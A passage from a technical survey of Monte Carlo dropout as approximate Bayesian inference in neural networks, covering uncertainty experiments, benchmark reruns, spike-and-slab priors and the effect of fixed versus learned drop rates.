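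Setting l to 1 while keeping λ fixed does not change the training loss, so the network and all its random passes stay the same, but the noise standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 0.03. The noise term is also the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between inputs comes from the masks.

In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that the uncertainty estimates are not calibrated, so a 95% interval need not contain the true value 95% of the time. They trace this to the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on the chosen covariance function. A standard deviation of 5 may be very large for a model whose other predictions have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but small for a model where they range from 10 to 15. They suggest ranking a new prediction's uncertainty against the uncertainties on the training set, which shows how uncertain the prediction is relative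 to the others but does not give a probability.

### Carbon dioxide, a rotated digit and a simulated agent

The first experiment used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and used them to extrapolate. None of the models continued the yearly cycle. Far from the data, the ordinary scaled pass predicted a value of 0 with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout on the same ReLU network had an equally wrong mean, but the spread of its predictions grew with distance from the data, as it did for a Gaussian process fitted for comparison.

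With tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded. Gal and Ghahramani explain the difference by the covariance functions that the two kinds of unit correspond to. Whether MC dropout's uncertainty grows far from the data therefore depends on the chosen nonlinearity. The tanh networks also had almost the same uncertainty at drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once training had converged, which Gal and Ghahramani took as a sign that the spread approaches that of the Gaussian process. These results come from a single small data set.

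A second dataset, of about 200 points on solar irradiance, had gaps for the models to fill. The Gaussian process and the dropout network both interpolated well, but the Gaussian process's intervals were too wide and dropout's were too narrow. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the narrowness to variational inference in general. The KL divergence from q to the posterior heavily penalises a q that puts mass where the posterior has little, so the best q tends to be too narrow.

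For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained a convolutional network on MNIST with dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5. They tested it on twelve images of a digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each. The predicted class was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. On the middle images, the scores for different classes overlapped across the masks, and the probability of the winning class varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A system could pass such an image to a person. This experiment does examine uncertainty, but only for one digit, and it does not show how often a wide spread goes with a wrong answer.

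The fourth experiment tested whether the uncertainty helps exploration. A simulated agent with nine eyes moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for green ones. A network estimated the value of each of five actions. The baseline agent took a random action with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0.05, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The other agent had a drop rate of 0.1 and used Thompson sampling: it drew one mask, made one pass and took the action with the highest estimate under that mask. After an initial period of random moves, it reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches, while the baseline took 175. It stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling, whereas the baseline by then mostly took the action with the highest estimate.

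This result shows that mask noise can guide exploration usefully, whether or not the amount of noise is right. The two agents differed in both their use of dropout during training and their rule for choosing actions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The baseline's long period of mostly random moves alone would have delayed its reward.

### Ten regression data sets

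The largest comparison used ten public data sets from the UCI repository, with between 308 and 515,345 examples. Each network had a single hidden layer, usually of 50 units. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with an older variational method by Alex Graves and with probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), a 2015 method that keeps a Gaussian distribution for each weight and updates it from the data. They averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data, except for the second-largest set, which had five splits, and the largest, which had one.

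The tests used two scores, root mean squared error (RMSE) and test log likelihood. RMSE uses only the mean prediction. Test log likelihood is the log of the predictive density at the true value, averaged over the test examples. For MC dropout, this density is the average over the passes of Gaussians with variance 1/τ, each centred on the prediction ŷₜ from one pass. If the prediction is 2 and the true value is 3, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 scores −1.4, one with standard deviation 10 scores −3.2, and one with standard deviation 0.1 scores −48.6, so overconfidence lowers the score far more than excessive caution does.

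On the Boston housing data, dropout had a log likelihood of −2.46, against −2.57 for PBP and −2.90 for the variational method. Their RMSEs were 2.97, 3.01 and 4.32, respectively. Dropout had the best log likelihood on all ten datasets, and the best or equal best RMSE on all but yacht hydrodynamics. Some of the leads were small. On Boston, dropout's RMSE was 0.04 lower than PBP's, with standard errors near 0.19.

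Gal and Ghahramani corrected the paper in October 2016. The original version had overstated dropout's standard errors by a factor of 4.5, giving 0.85 instead of 0.19 for the Boston RMSE. The factor is about √20, the ratio of the standard deviation over 20 splits to the standard error of their mean. They also reported that the networks had not finished training, because they had trained for only 400 passes through the data to match PBP's running time. With 4,000 passes, the RMSE fell from 1.11 to 0.72 on the yacht set, below PBP's 1.02, and from 1.66 to 1.09 on an energy-efficiency set.

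### The rerun of 2018

By then, other researchers had published methods that appeared to beat dropout on these data sets. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, pointed out that the newer methods had been trained to convergence, while the baselines they were compared with came, directly or indirectly, from the short runs. They retrained dropout for 4,000 passes on nine of the data sets, choosing τ and the drop rate by the 2016 procedure in one version and by grid search on a validation set, a fifth of the training data, in the other.

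The grid search also fixed a flaw in the 2016 search, which had chosen the same settings for every split. Some examples that had influenced those settings were therefore test examples in later splits. Choosing the settings separately for each split changed the results little on most datasets and improved them on a few.

The table gives average test log likelihoods, where higher is better. VMG and PBP-MV, two of the newer methods, let the weights within a layer be correlated.

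| Data set | Dropout, 2016 | Dropout, 2018 grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.54 |
| Concrete strength | −3.04 | −2.93 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Energy efficiency | −1.99 | −1.21 | −1.06 | −1.01 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Naval propulsion | 3.80 | 4.45 | 2.46 | 4.85 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | −2.82 | −2.78 |
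| Protein structure | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.84 | −2.77 |
| Red wine quality | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.97 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | −1.55 | −1.25 | −1.30 | −1.64 |

VMG beats the 2016 dropout figures on five datasets and ties on one, but it beats the retuned figures on only two. PBP-MV still beats retuned dropout on five of the nine. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that dropout is best on some datasets and second only to PBP-MV on the others. This slightly overstates dropout's results, because two of the newer methods score higher than dropout on the energy, naval and protein datasets.

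The rerun retrained only dropout. The figures for the newer methods come from their own papers, each with its own tuning. The new comparison also omits the original form of PBP, dropout's main rival in 2016. The study shows that several claims of superiority over dropout depended on comparisons with an undertrained baseline, but it does not establish a ranking of the methods.

### Fit and uncertainty in the scores

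RMSE measures only fit. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) describes log likelihood as a trade-off between the fit of the mean and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and in these experiments fit accounts for most of the difference in log likelihood between methods. A model with constant Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation equals its test RMSE, has a log likelihood of about −1.42 − log(RMSE). For the Boston RMSEs this gives −2.88 for the variational method, −2.52 for PBP and −2.51 for dropout, all close to the published values. About 0.37 of dropout's 0.44 lead over the variational method therefore comes from its smaller errors.

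Gal and Ghahramani's control experiment also supports this. With the drop rate set to zero, so there was no spread across masks, the Boston log likelihood was −2.59, nearly equal to PBP's. Dropout raised it by 0.13, and part of that gain came from a lower RMSE. These results also depend on the settings, since the search picked the τ with the best log likelihood on validation data.

Even when better uncertainty raises the test log likelihood, a higher score need not mean that an approximation is closer to the posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise varied with the input, using a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Artificially widened approximations scored better on test data. The best-scoring one put the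 slope between −0.29 and 1.99, a range that includes zero and so leaves open whether there is any relationship. Approximations with too little uncertainty can also score well. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods, including dropout, on small artificial problems. Where the training data had a gap, PBP scored −0.25 against −0.42 for the posterior sampled by MCMC, although PBP's uncertainty in the gap was far too small. The regression benchmark therefore cannot show whether dropout's q resembles the posterior. That requires a comparison with sampled posteriors, which Yao and colleagues note other researchers had already made for dropout by 2016.

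A more direct test of whether the spread is useful is to set aside the cases the model is least certain about. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, using networks trained with dropout on some 35,000 photographs of retinas to detect an eye disease. They evaluated the same networks with one scaled pass and with 100 random passes (MC dropout). On all the test images, accuracy was 84.2% with the single pass and 84.5% with MC dropout. When they referred the half of the images each method was least certain about to a doctor, accuracy on the rest rose to 86.1% with the single pass and 91.3% with MC dropout. Since the networks were identical and their accuracy on all the images was nearly the same, MC dropout's larger gain comes from ordering the cases better by uncertainty.

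Methods also ranked differently on the retina test than on the small regression sets. In a 2016 comparison on the regression sets, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight had an average rank of 7.5, while dropout was second to last with 12.1. On the retina images, the variational method reached 88.1% after referring half of them, below dropout. Filos and colleagues conclude that heavy tuning on small data sets may have produced rankings that do not carry over to larger problems. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) agrees that the field relied too much on these data sets, but argues against abandoning regression tests, since most newer work covers only image classification and could miss failures on regression.

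## 2016: how dropout's approximating distribution relates to a spike-and-slab

MC dropout ranked the retina photographs well, but a good ranking is not enough to determine what the spread of q means. That depends on the shape of q, which several papers describe as a spike-and-slab distribution. The term can also describe a prior. A spike-and-slab prior is an assumption about the network, while a spike-and-slab q is a choice of inference method, so an analyst can adopt either without the other.

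### Two spikes and a Gaussian prior

In Gal and Ghahramani's paper, only the approximating distribution q resembles a spike-and-slab. At the suggested σ of 10⁻³³, however, both of its components are spikes, one at zero and one at the trained value m, whereas a slab would spread over a wide range. Gal later called dropout's behaviour "spike and spike".

The Gaussian prior in the same paper has no spike. Bayes' rule only reweights the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior has no spike at zero either, whatever the data. In the one-weight example, the posterior is a single smooth hump, and q puts half its probability at 0 only because the user chose to switch the unit off half the time.

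In *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2019) call Gal and Ghahramani's q a spike-and-slab. They write its weights as W = M diag(z), where M is a Gaussian matrix and z is the dropout mask. This has the form of a spike-and-slab if M has mean m and the tiny width σ, but the slab is then 10⁻³³ wide. They also call q equivalent to their own model, in which dropout noise is exactly a spike-and-slab prior. The two distributions belong to the same family, but the prior's slab is centred at zero with a width chosen before seeing the data, while q's slab is centred at the trained value m.

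Some later papers mix dropout and spike-and-slab distributions further. *FedBIAD* (2023), a method for training one network across many devices, gives each row of weights a point mass at zero plus a Gaussian, and presents this as a proxy for dropout. The user sets the probability of zero in advance, so it is not evidence of whether the row is needed to fit the data.

### A prior that allows exact zeros

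In *Deep Insights*, the sixth chapter of *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) acknowledged the mismatch between dropout's q and the Gaussian prior. The constants in the KL divergence grow as σ shrinks, so choosing the length-scale by maximising the ELBO gives an absurdly large value. Gal took this as a sign that the model was wrong for this q and looked for priors that suited q better. One prior allowed only the numbers that a computer can represent, and gave the same penalty on m as before. The other was a spike-and-slab prior, which Nilesh Tripuraneni had suggested.

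Researchers wanted such a prior before dropout existed. Gal recounts that David MacKay, in his 1992 thesis, reported a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, later one of dropout's inventors, that an ideal prior for a neural network would set some weights to exactly zero. Nowlan and Hinton approximated this in 1992 with a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, and searched for the MAP estimate. MacKay saw the narrow Gaussian's nonzero width as a computational compromise and hoped someone would find a sound way to use exact zeros.

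For the vector w of K weights leaving one unit, Gal's prior is

prior(w) = f δ₀ + (1 − f) N(0, I/l²).

Here δ₀ is a point mass at zero, f is the prior probability that the whole unit is off, and l is the length-scale.

Gal did not pick the shape of q in advance. The only restriction is that q is a product of independent factors, one per unit. To find the best factor for one unit, Gal held the others fixed and used the calculus of variations, which finds an optimal function in the way that ordinary calculus finds an optimal number. Setting the derivative of the KL divergence to zero, with the constraint that the factor's total probability is one, gives

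q*(w) ∝ exp(E[log p(Y | W)]) × prior(w),

where Y is the data, W is all the weights, and the average E runs over the other units' weights under q. This is a known result, and it has the form of Bayes' rule with an averaged log likelihood in place of the usual one.

The first factor has a closed form for linear models. For deep networks it does not, and Gal labelled it the "nasty distribution" and replaced it with a Gaussian N(w; m, σ²I), whose m and σ training then adjusts to maximise the ELBO. Multiplying this Gaussian by the prior gives

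q(w) = α/(1 + α) δ₀ + 1/(1 + α) N(m/(1 + l²σ²), σ²I/(1 + l²σ²)),

with

α = f/(1 − f) × (1 + 1/(l²σ²))^(K/2) × exp(−‖m‖² / (2σ²(1 + l²σ²))).

This q is a true spike-and-slab. α is the odds that the unit is off, so its drop rate is α/(1 + α). The formula multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of two densities, exactly as if the weights had been measured once, with result m and known noise variance σ².

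The one-weight model from the variable-selection example confirms this reading. Its likelihood for an observation of 2, as a function of w, is a Gaussian with m = 2 and σ = 1, so the Gaussian replacement introduces no error. With f = 0.5 and l = 1, α is 0.52, the drop rate is 0.34 and the slab is N(1, 1/2), which is the exact posterior found earlier. In a deep network the averaged likelihood can have any shape, and Gal gives no bound on the error of the replacement.

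Gal's derivation makes dropout's q look sensible for a network whose units may be entirely absent, but it doesn't explain q for the network in the 2016 paper, which has a Gaussian prior. The recipe multiplies the prior by a Gaussian, so the spike in q comes directly from the spike in the prior. With a Gaussian prior, the same recipe gives a plain Gaussian q with no mass at zero.

### A drop rate that depends on the data

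Suppose a unit has one outgoing weight, with f = 0.5, l = 1 and σ = 0.5. Then α = 2.24 × exp(−1.6 m²), and the drop rate is about

- 0.69 at m = 0,
- 0.31 at m = 1,
- 0.004 at m = 2.

The rate at m = 0 is higher than the prior's 0.5 because a measurement near zero is more probable if the weight is off. If σ is very large, so that the data contain almost no information about the weight, the rate returns to f. When the unit is on, its weight follows N(0.8m, 0.2), with a standard deviation of 0.45.

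Training changes m and σ, so here the data determine each unit's drop rate. Ordinary dropout gives the same rate to an essential unit and a useless one, and the data affect q only through m. In his slides, *Dropout talk*, Eric Nalisnick makes the same objection to Gal and Ghahramani's version, that the noise distribution is part of the posterior approximation but does not depend on the data.

In the one-weight model with noise variance 1 and the spike-and-slab prior, the exact posterior probability that the weight is off is 0.59 after an observation of 0, 0.34 after an observation of 2, and 0.03 after an observation of 4. Dropout with p = 0.5 keeps this probability at 0.5 for all three observations, and with the weight decay from the derivation it fits m = 0, 1 and 2 respectively. At m = 0 its two spikes coincide, so q puts all its probability on a weight of zero. The exact posterior after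 an observation of 0 still has a variance of 0.21 under the spike-and-slab prior and 0.5 under the Gaussian prior.

Gal describes dropout as a proxy for training with the derived q. Both procedures draw a random mask, run the network and apply a penalty similar to weight decay. The derived version also adds Gaussian noise to the weights of the units that remain and computes each unit's drop rate from its weights. Gal suggests that a grid search over drop rates partly mimics computing them. But a grid search usually picks one rate for a layer or the whole network, so it cannot reproduce the differences in drop rate between units.

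With a Gaussian prior, the drop rate is a parameter of q alone, but with the spike-and-slab prior it is determined by m, σ, l and f. Raising f raises the rate but also changes the model, so ELBOs computed with different values of f are bounds on the evidence of different models. Gal offers this as a possible reason why, in one set of experiments, the drop rate with the higher ELBO gave the worse test log likelihood.

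### The limit of a very narrow slab

Gal writes that letting σ tend to zero recovers dropout's spike and spike, with a data-dependent dropout probability "which tends towards 1". In the formula, the drop rate tends to 1 only if m is zero or shrinks fast enough along with σ. For any fixed nonzero m, the exponential falls much faster than the power of 1/σ grows, so α and the drop rate go to 0. The table gives the drop rate for one weight with f = 0.5 and l = 1.

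| σ | m = 0 | m = 0.1 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.86 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | below 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 to any practical precision |

The sentence must therefore refer either to the probability of keeping the unit or only to units with m = 0. The first meaning is plausible because Gal uses p for the keep probability earlier in the chapter and for the drop rate in this part.

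On either reading, the limit differs from ordinary dropout. As σ goes to zero with the prior fixed, q collapses to a single point at m, which gives a network without dropout. To hold the drop rate at 0.5, m would have to shrink from 0.22 at σ = 0.1 to 0.03 at σ = 0.01, so the two spikes would merge.

An analyst could instead push the prior probability f towards 1 as σ shrinks. At σ = 0.1, a unit with m = 1 has a drop rate of 0.5 if 1 − f is about 3 × 10⁻²¹, a prior under which practically every unit is useless. Even then, the rate is 0.5 only for units of that size. It would be 0.00003 for a unit with m = 1.1 and above 0.9999 for one with m = 0.9. Ordinary dropout switches off large and small units equally often. With one σ and one f for all units, this family can do that only if every unit's weights have the same total size.

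### Why Gal did not train it

Gal did not implement the method because α contains the exponential of −‖m‖², which falls to zero so quickly that the calculation can become numerically unstable. The problem is worse in wide layers, because ‖m‖² sums over all K outgoing weights and the power in α also grows with K. For a unit with 100 outgoing weights, and f, l and σ as in the first example, the probability of keeping the unit is less than one in a billion if every entry of m is 0.6, and so is the probability of dropping it if every entry is 0.8. Computing log α instead of α would avoid underflow and overflow, but the rate would still be almost exactly 0 or 1 for nearly every unit.

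A drop rate that depends on m also complicates training, because a gradient computed with a fixed mask, as in ordinary dropout, omits the effect of m on the drop rate. The same problem occurs whenever training adjusts the drop rate.

### Networks trained with a spike-and-slab q

Other researchers trained networks with a spike-and-slab q but did not compute the drop rate from Gal's formula. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016) report in *Robustly representing uncertainty through sampling in deep neural networks* that Christos Louizos combined dropout with additive Gaussian noise on the weights in 2015. The networks learned a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and a drop rate for each unit. This more than doubled the number of learned parameters, and the networks did not consistently outperform standard ones. Gal objected that Louizos's work used a loose bound for the KL divergence between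 the spike-and-slab q and the spike-and-slab prior.

McClure and Kriegeskorte wanted the wider q without the extra parameters. Their *spike-and-slab dropout* randomly switches off units, as in dropout, and multiplies each remaining weight by its own draw from N(1, s²). A weight with trained value m is then either 0 or a draw from N(m, s²m²). The user sets the drop rate and s, and training learns only m.

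They used a drop rate of 0.5 and tuned s² on validation data, choosing 1/3 for fully connected networks and 1/9 for convolutional ones. More noise made the networks underfit. At s² = 1/3, the slab for a weight with m = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58. The weight's total variance is 0.42, compared with 0.25 for ordinary dropout at the same rate. Because the noise scales with the size of the weight, a large weight helps training only if the network can tolerate large variation in it.

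The prior in this method is also a spike-and-slab, written as Kuo and Mallick's product of an indicator and a Gaussian effect. McClure and Kriegeskorte approximate the joint posterior of the indicator and the effect with independent factors for each. If the prior probability of an indicator equals the keep probability in q, the indicators' KL divergence is zero, leaving only the Gaussian part.

McClure and Kriegeskorte's objective departs from variational inference here. The KL divergence for a Gaussian weight contains a squared-mean term, which is ordinary weight decay, and further terms that depend on the width of the slab. They keep only the first and note that the rest add up to at least zero. But the width here depends on m, so the omitted terms affect training. For a weight with m = 0.1, s² = 1/3 and a standard normal prior, the divergence is 2.36 and the part they keep is 0.005. Weight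 decay pulls such a weight to zero, but the full divergence would push it up towards 0.87, because a slab that shrinks with its weight moves away from the wide prior. The simplified loss can also be lower than the true variational loss, so it no longer guarantees a lower bound on the evidence.

McClure and Kriegeskorte compared the method with four simpler kinds of noise on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives test error in percent, averaged over 100 random passes except in the first row, where the network has no noise.

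| Noise | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with weight decay | 1.64 | 0.70 | 19.44 |
| Masks on weights | 1.30 | 0.59 | 17.03 |
| Gaussian on weights | 1.27 | 0.49 | 17.02 |
| Masks on units (dropout) | 1.42 | 0.46 | 9.31 |
| Gaussian on units | 1.37 | 0.37 | 8.89 |
| Spike-and-slab dropout | 1.23 | 0.44 | 10.45 |

Spike-and-slab dropout had the lowest error only on the fully connected MNIST network, where it misclassified four fewer images in 10,000 than Gaussian noise on the weights. On CIFAR-10 it was much better than either kind of noise on the weights, but worse than either kind of noise on the units.

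McClure and Kriegeskorte based their case for the method on its uncertainty estimates. They added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the test images and checked whether the networks' predicted probabilities matched how often they were right. Applying noise to individual weights gave better-calibrated probabilities than applying it to whole units, but noise on units gave the convolutional networks better accuracy. Spike-and-slab dropout had good calibration and accuracy close to that of ordinary dropout. In a small experiment with two clusters of points in a plane, uncertainty also grew faster away from the data with noise on weights, or on both weights and units, than with noise on units alone.

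These results support adding a slab to dropout's q, at least for calibration on noisy images. They are not evidence for the spike-and-slab prior over the Gaussian one, because the drop rate was fixed and the simplified objective uses the same weight decay that a Gaussian prior would give. A better calibration score, like a better test log likelihood, does not establish that q is closer to either model's posterior.

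A later network came closer to the model in Gal's thesis. In *Knowing What You Know in Brain Segmentation Using Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Rho and colleagues (2019) put a spike-and-slab prior on each filter (a small set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position), with f = 0.5 and a slab standard deviation of 0.1. They learned a drop rate for each filter and a mean and width for each weight, using a smooth approximation to the coin toss. They kept the width terms that the 2016 method had omitted from the KL divergence.

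McClure and colleagues trained three versions of one network to label 50 types of region in brain scans, reproducing the output of FreeSurfer, a program that can take a day or more per person. They trained on 9,184 scans and scored each version's overlap with FreeSurfer's labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 1,148 new scans from the same sources, the MAP version scored 0.779, ordinary MC dropout 0.776 and the spike-and-slab version 0.837. On 418 scans from a site not used in training, the scores were 0.733, 0.737 and 0.792. The spike-and-slab version's uncertainty also better predicted which points in a scan the network had labelled wrongly and which scans human raters had judged to be of poor quality.

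This was a large gain over ordinary dropout, whose keep probability of 0.9 came from a search over four values. But the new version had a different prior, learned drop rates and learned widths, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. The gain could have come entirely from the learned widths, which need no spike at zero.

Learned rates also recover the posterior inclusion probability, which variable selection aims to estimate. *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) puts spike-and-slab distributions on whole units in both the prior and q, and training removes units with a low fitted inclusion probability. Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also obtain an inclusion probability for every unit and use the idea to compress the network. With ordinary dropout, the corresponding number for every unit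 is the keep probability the user set before training.

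## 2016 to 2017: the fixed drop rate and the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but when the drop rate is fixed before training, the masks are as random after a million examples as after ten. If the spread of q doesn't shrink with more data, it is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*.

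### A spread without the data in it

Osband's example was a linear network that estimates the mean of some data. Its prediction is the sum of K weights, each multiplied by its own mask entry. The 2016 derivation contained an error. Two later papers corrected it and kept the conclusion: Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*. Without weight decay, training gives every weight the same value,

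w = ȳ / (1 + p(K − 1)),

where ȳ is the average of the data. Under random masks the prediction has mean pKw and variance p(1 − p)Kw², so its standard deviation is always √((1 − p)/(pK)) times its mean. Neither the number of observations nor their noise appears in this ratio. The user sets it by choosing a width and a drop rate.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula on a network with 500 weights and 3,200 observations with mean 10. At a drop rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The trained network's variance was 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. The variance of the sample mean, which an exact analysis with a vague prior would give, is 0.0003 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. The network's variance therefore rose by about a third while the true uncertainty rose a hundredfold. Dropout's variance can't measure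 aleatoric uncertainty either, since it hardly responds to the noise.

The spread also scales with the size of the prediction. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained nonlinear networks on noise-free curves, the spread was largest where the curve was highest. They also fitted a constant function with noisy observations. If the last layer had a bias, which dropout never masks, the network's weights went to zero, the bias took the value of the constant, and the spread was zero. Without the bias, the spread was constant and depended on the drop rate. These experiments varied the noise, the function and the rate, but not the number of examples. Osband and colleagues varied the number of examples on a small regression task, using two hidden layers of 20 units, and the dropout distribution did not narrow as data were added.

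They also proved a more general lemma that holds for any architecture. If the training loss is an average over the data plus a fixed regulariser, duplicating every example leaves the loss, and therefore the trained weights and the spread over dropout masks, unchanged. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and its fixed regulariser does not match Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, in which weight decay shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the variational reading, duplicating the data therefore does change the weights, and the one-weight model below shows in which direction.

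A spread that never narrows matters most if an agent uses it to decide when to stop exploring. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, without knowing which is which. If it uses Thompson sampling from a reasonable posterior, the total reward it loses by choosing the worse option grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. Osband and colleagues proved that with dropout at a fixed rate, the loss grows in proportion to the number of choices, because there is always some chance that the mask switches off every unit that contributes to the estimate for the better option.

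That chance alone is tiny in a wide network, and they describe their bound as very conservative. But by a rough calculation, with ε = 0.1, a drop rate of 0.5 and 50 units estimating each option, the agent picks the worse option about 18% of the time, however long it has been learning. The simulated agent in Gal and Ghahramani's experiment had levelled off for the same reason.

The objection has less force when only the order of the uncertainties matters. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* reports that MC dropout's estimates of epistemic uncertainty on a classification task fell into a narrow range, consistent with Osband's analysis. Such estimates may be good enough for picking the single most uncertain example, but the method studied in that paper needed scores with accurate absolute values, and used another approximation.

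### One weight and N observations

Gal's thesis, also from 2016, works out dropout in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. The model is Y = Xw + ε, with unit noise and a standard normal prior on each of Q weights. Dropout's q sets each weight to m with probability p and to zero otherwise. Leaving out constants and multiplying the negative ELBO by two, *Deep Insights* obtains the objective

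‖Y − pXm‖² + p(1 − p) mᵀ diag(XᵀX) m + p‖m‖² − 2Q H(p),

which training should minimise. The first two terms are the expected squared error, split as before into error and variance. The other two come from the KL divergence, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the coin toss. For a given p, the best m is

m = (p XᵀX + (1 − p) diag(XᵀX) + I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

The sum of the first two matrices has the same diagonal as XᵀX, but its off-diagonal entries are multiplied by p. Dropout thus makes the fit less sensitive to correlated inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, m equals the MAP estimate at any drop rate.

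Osband's objection is easy to test in the simplest case of this model. There is one weight, every input is 1, and all N observations equal 1, although the model allows for noise. The exact posterior is normal with mean N/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1). Dropout gives m = N/(N + 1), and q has variance p(1 − p)m².

With p = 0.9, that variance is 0.073 after 9 observations, reasonably close to the exact value of 0.1. After 99 observations it has risen to 0.088, while the exact variance has fallen to 0.01. From then on it stays close to 0.09. Duplicating a set of 9 observations therefore raises the variance of this q from 0.073 to 0.081. The shrinking weight decay only lets m approach 1, and q widens as m grows because the mask switches off a larger weight.

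The mean of q is also wrong. It equals pm, which tends to 0.9. After a million observations, q has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the exact posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001.

### Learning the drop rate

The objection has two possible answers. Nalisnick and colleagues argue for treating the noise as a prior, for which a fixed rate is natural. The other answer keeps the variational reading and lets the drop rate depend on the data. If p is a parameter of q, like m, then maximizing the ELBO should determine its value.

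Gal proved for linear regression that the best p then tends to 1 as the data grow. When the objective is divided by N, the entropy term vanishes in the limit, leaving a linear regression with an extra penalty on the weights, of strength 1/p − 1. This penalty does not shrink as the data grow, so any drop rate above zero makes the fit worse. With one weight, the objective's limit is 1 − p, which is smallest with no dropout. So q does collapse to a point when the data are unlimited, as a posterior should.

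The proof concerns the limit and leaves open how fast q gets there. The one-weight case can be solved for any N. Putting the best m into Gal's objective leaves

N − pN²/(N + 1) − 2H(p),

and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

best drop rate = 1 / (1 + exp(N² / (2(N + 1)))).

| Observations | Exact posterior variance | Best drop rate | Variance of q at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
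| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻²² |

The spread now shrinks far too fast. After 9 observations it is about a seventh of what it should be, and the arbitrary choice of p = 0.9 gives a variance closer to the exact one than the optimised p does. After 99 observations, a user would in practice never see a mask that switches the weight off.

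The reason is that q can only put mass at 0 and at m. The best split is proportional to the exact posterior density at each point. After 9 observations the posterior is normal with mean 0.9 and variance 0.1. Its density at 0 is 1/57 of its density at 0.9, so the odds of dropping the weight are 1 to 57. These odds reflect how plausible it is that the weight is exactly zero, and they fall exponentially with the number of observations. The posterior variance around 0.9, which is the actual epistemic uncertainty, falls only as 1/N, and q cannot represent it.

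With many weights, the same objective can make the variance too large. Suppose the network receives 100 copies of the input, each with its own weight and all with the same drop rate, and sees 999 observations of 1. The best drop rate under Gal's objective is 0.46, which gives an output variance of 0.0083, about eight times the exact 0.0010. Dropping one of 100 similar weights hardly hurts the fit, while the entropy term rewards randomness in every weight. With a million observations, the best rate is about 2 × 10⁻²², and the variance is again far too small. Learning p fixes the problem Osband raised about the limit of infinite data, but with finite data the variance can still be far too large or too small.

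### When a higher ELBO predicts worse

Gal and Mark van der Wilk examined whether the ELBO is a good guide for choosing the drop rate in a deep network. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on a one-dimensional regression problem, at drop rates of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Training did not converge at 0.9. They tried three values of the noise precision τ, which the user fixes in this setup.

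At precisions τ = 50 and τ = 20, drop rates with a higher ELBO also had a higher test log likelihood. At τ = 10, however, a drop rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse test log likelihood. At all three precisions, the ELBO was highest at a drop rate of 0.5.

The fitted curves suggest why the first two cases looked better. At τ = 50, the model assumes a noise variance of only 0.02, and without dropout it could not cover the scatter in the data. Raising the drop rate widened the predictions until they covered it. The spread from the masks made up for aleatoric noise that the model lacked, so the better score there is not evidence of better epistemic uncertainty. At τ = 10, the noise term was already wide enough, and dropout made the fit worse.

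Gal called the result "perplexing" and proposed four possible causes.

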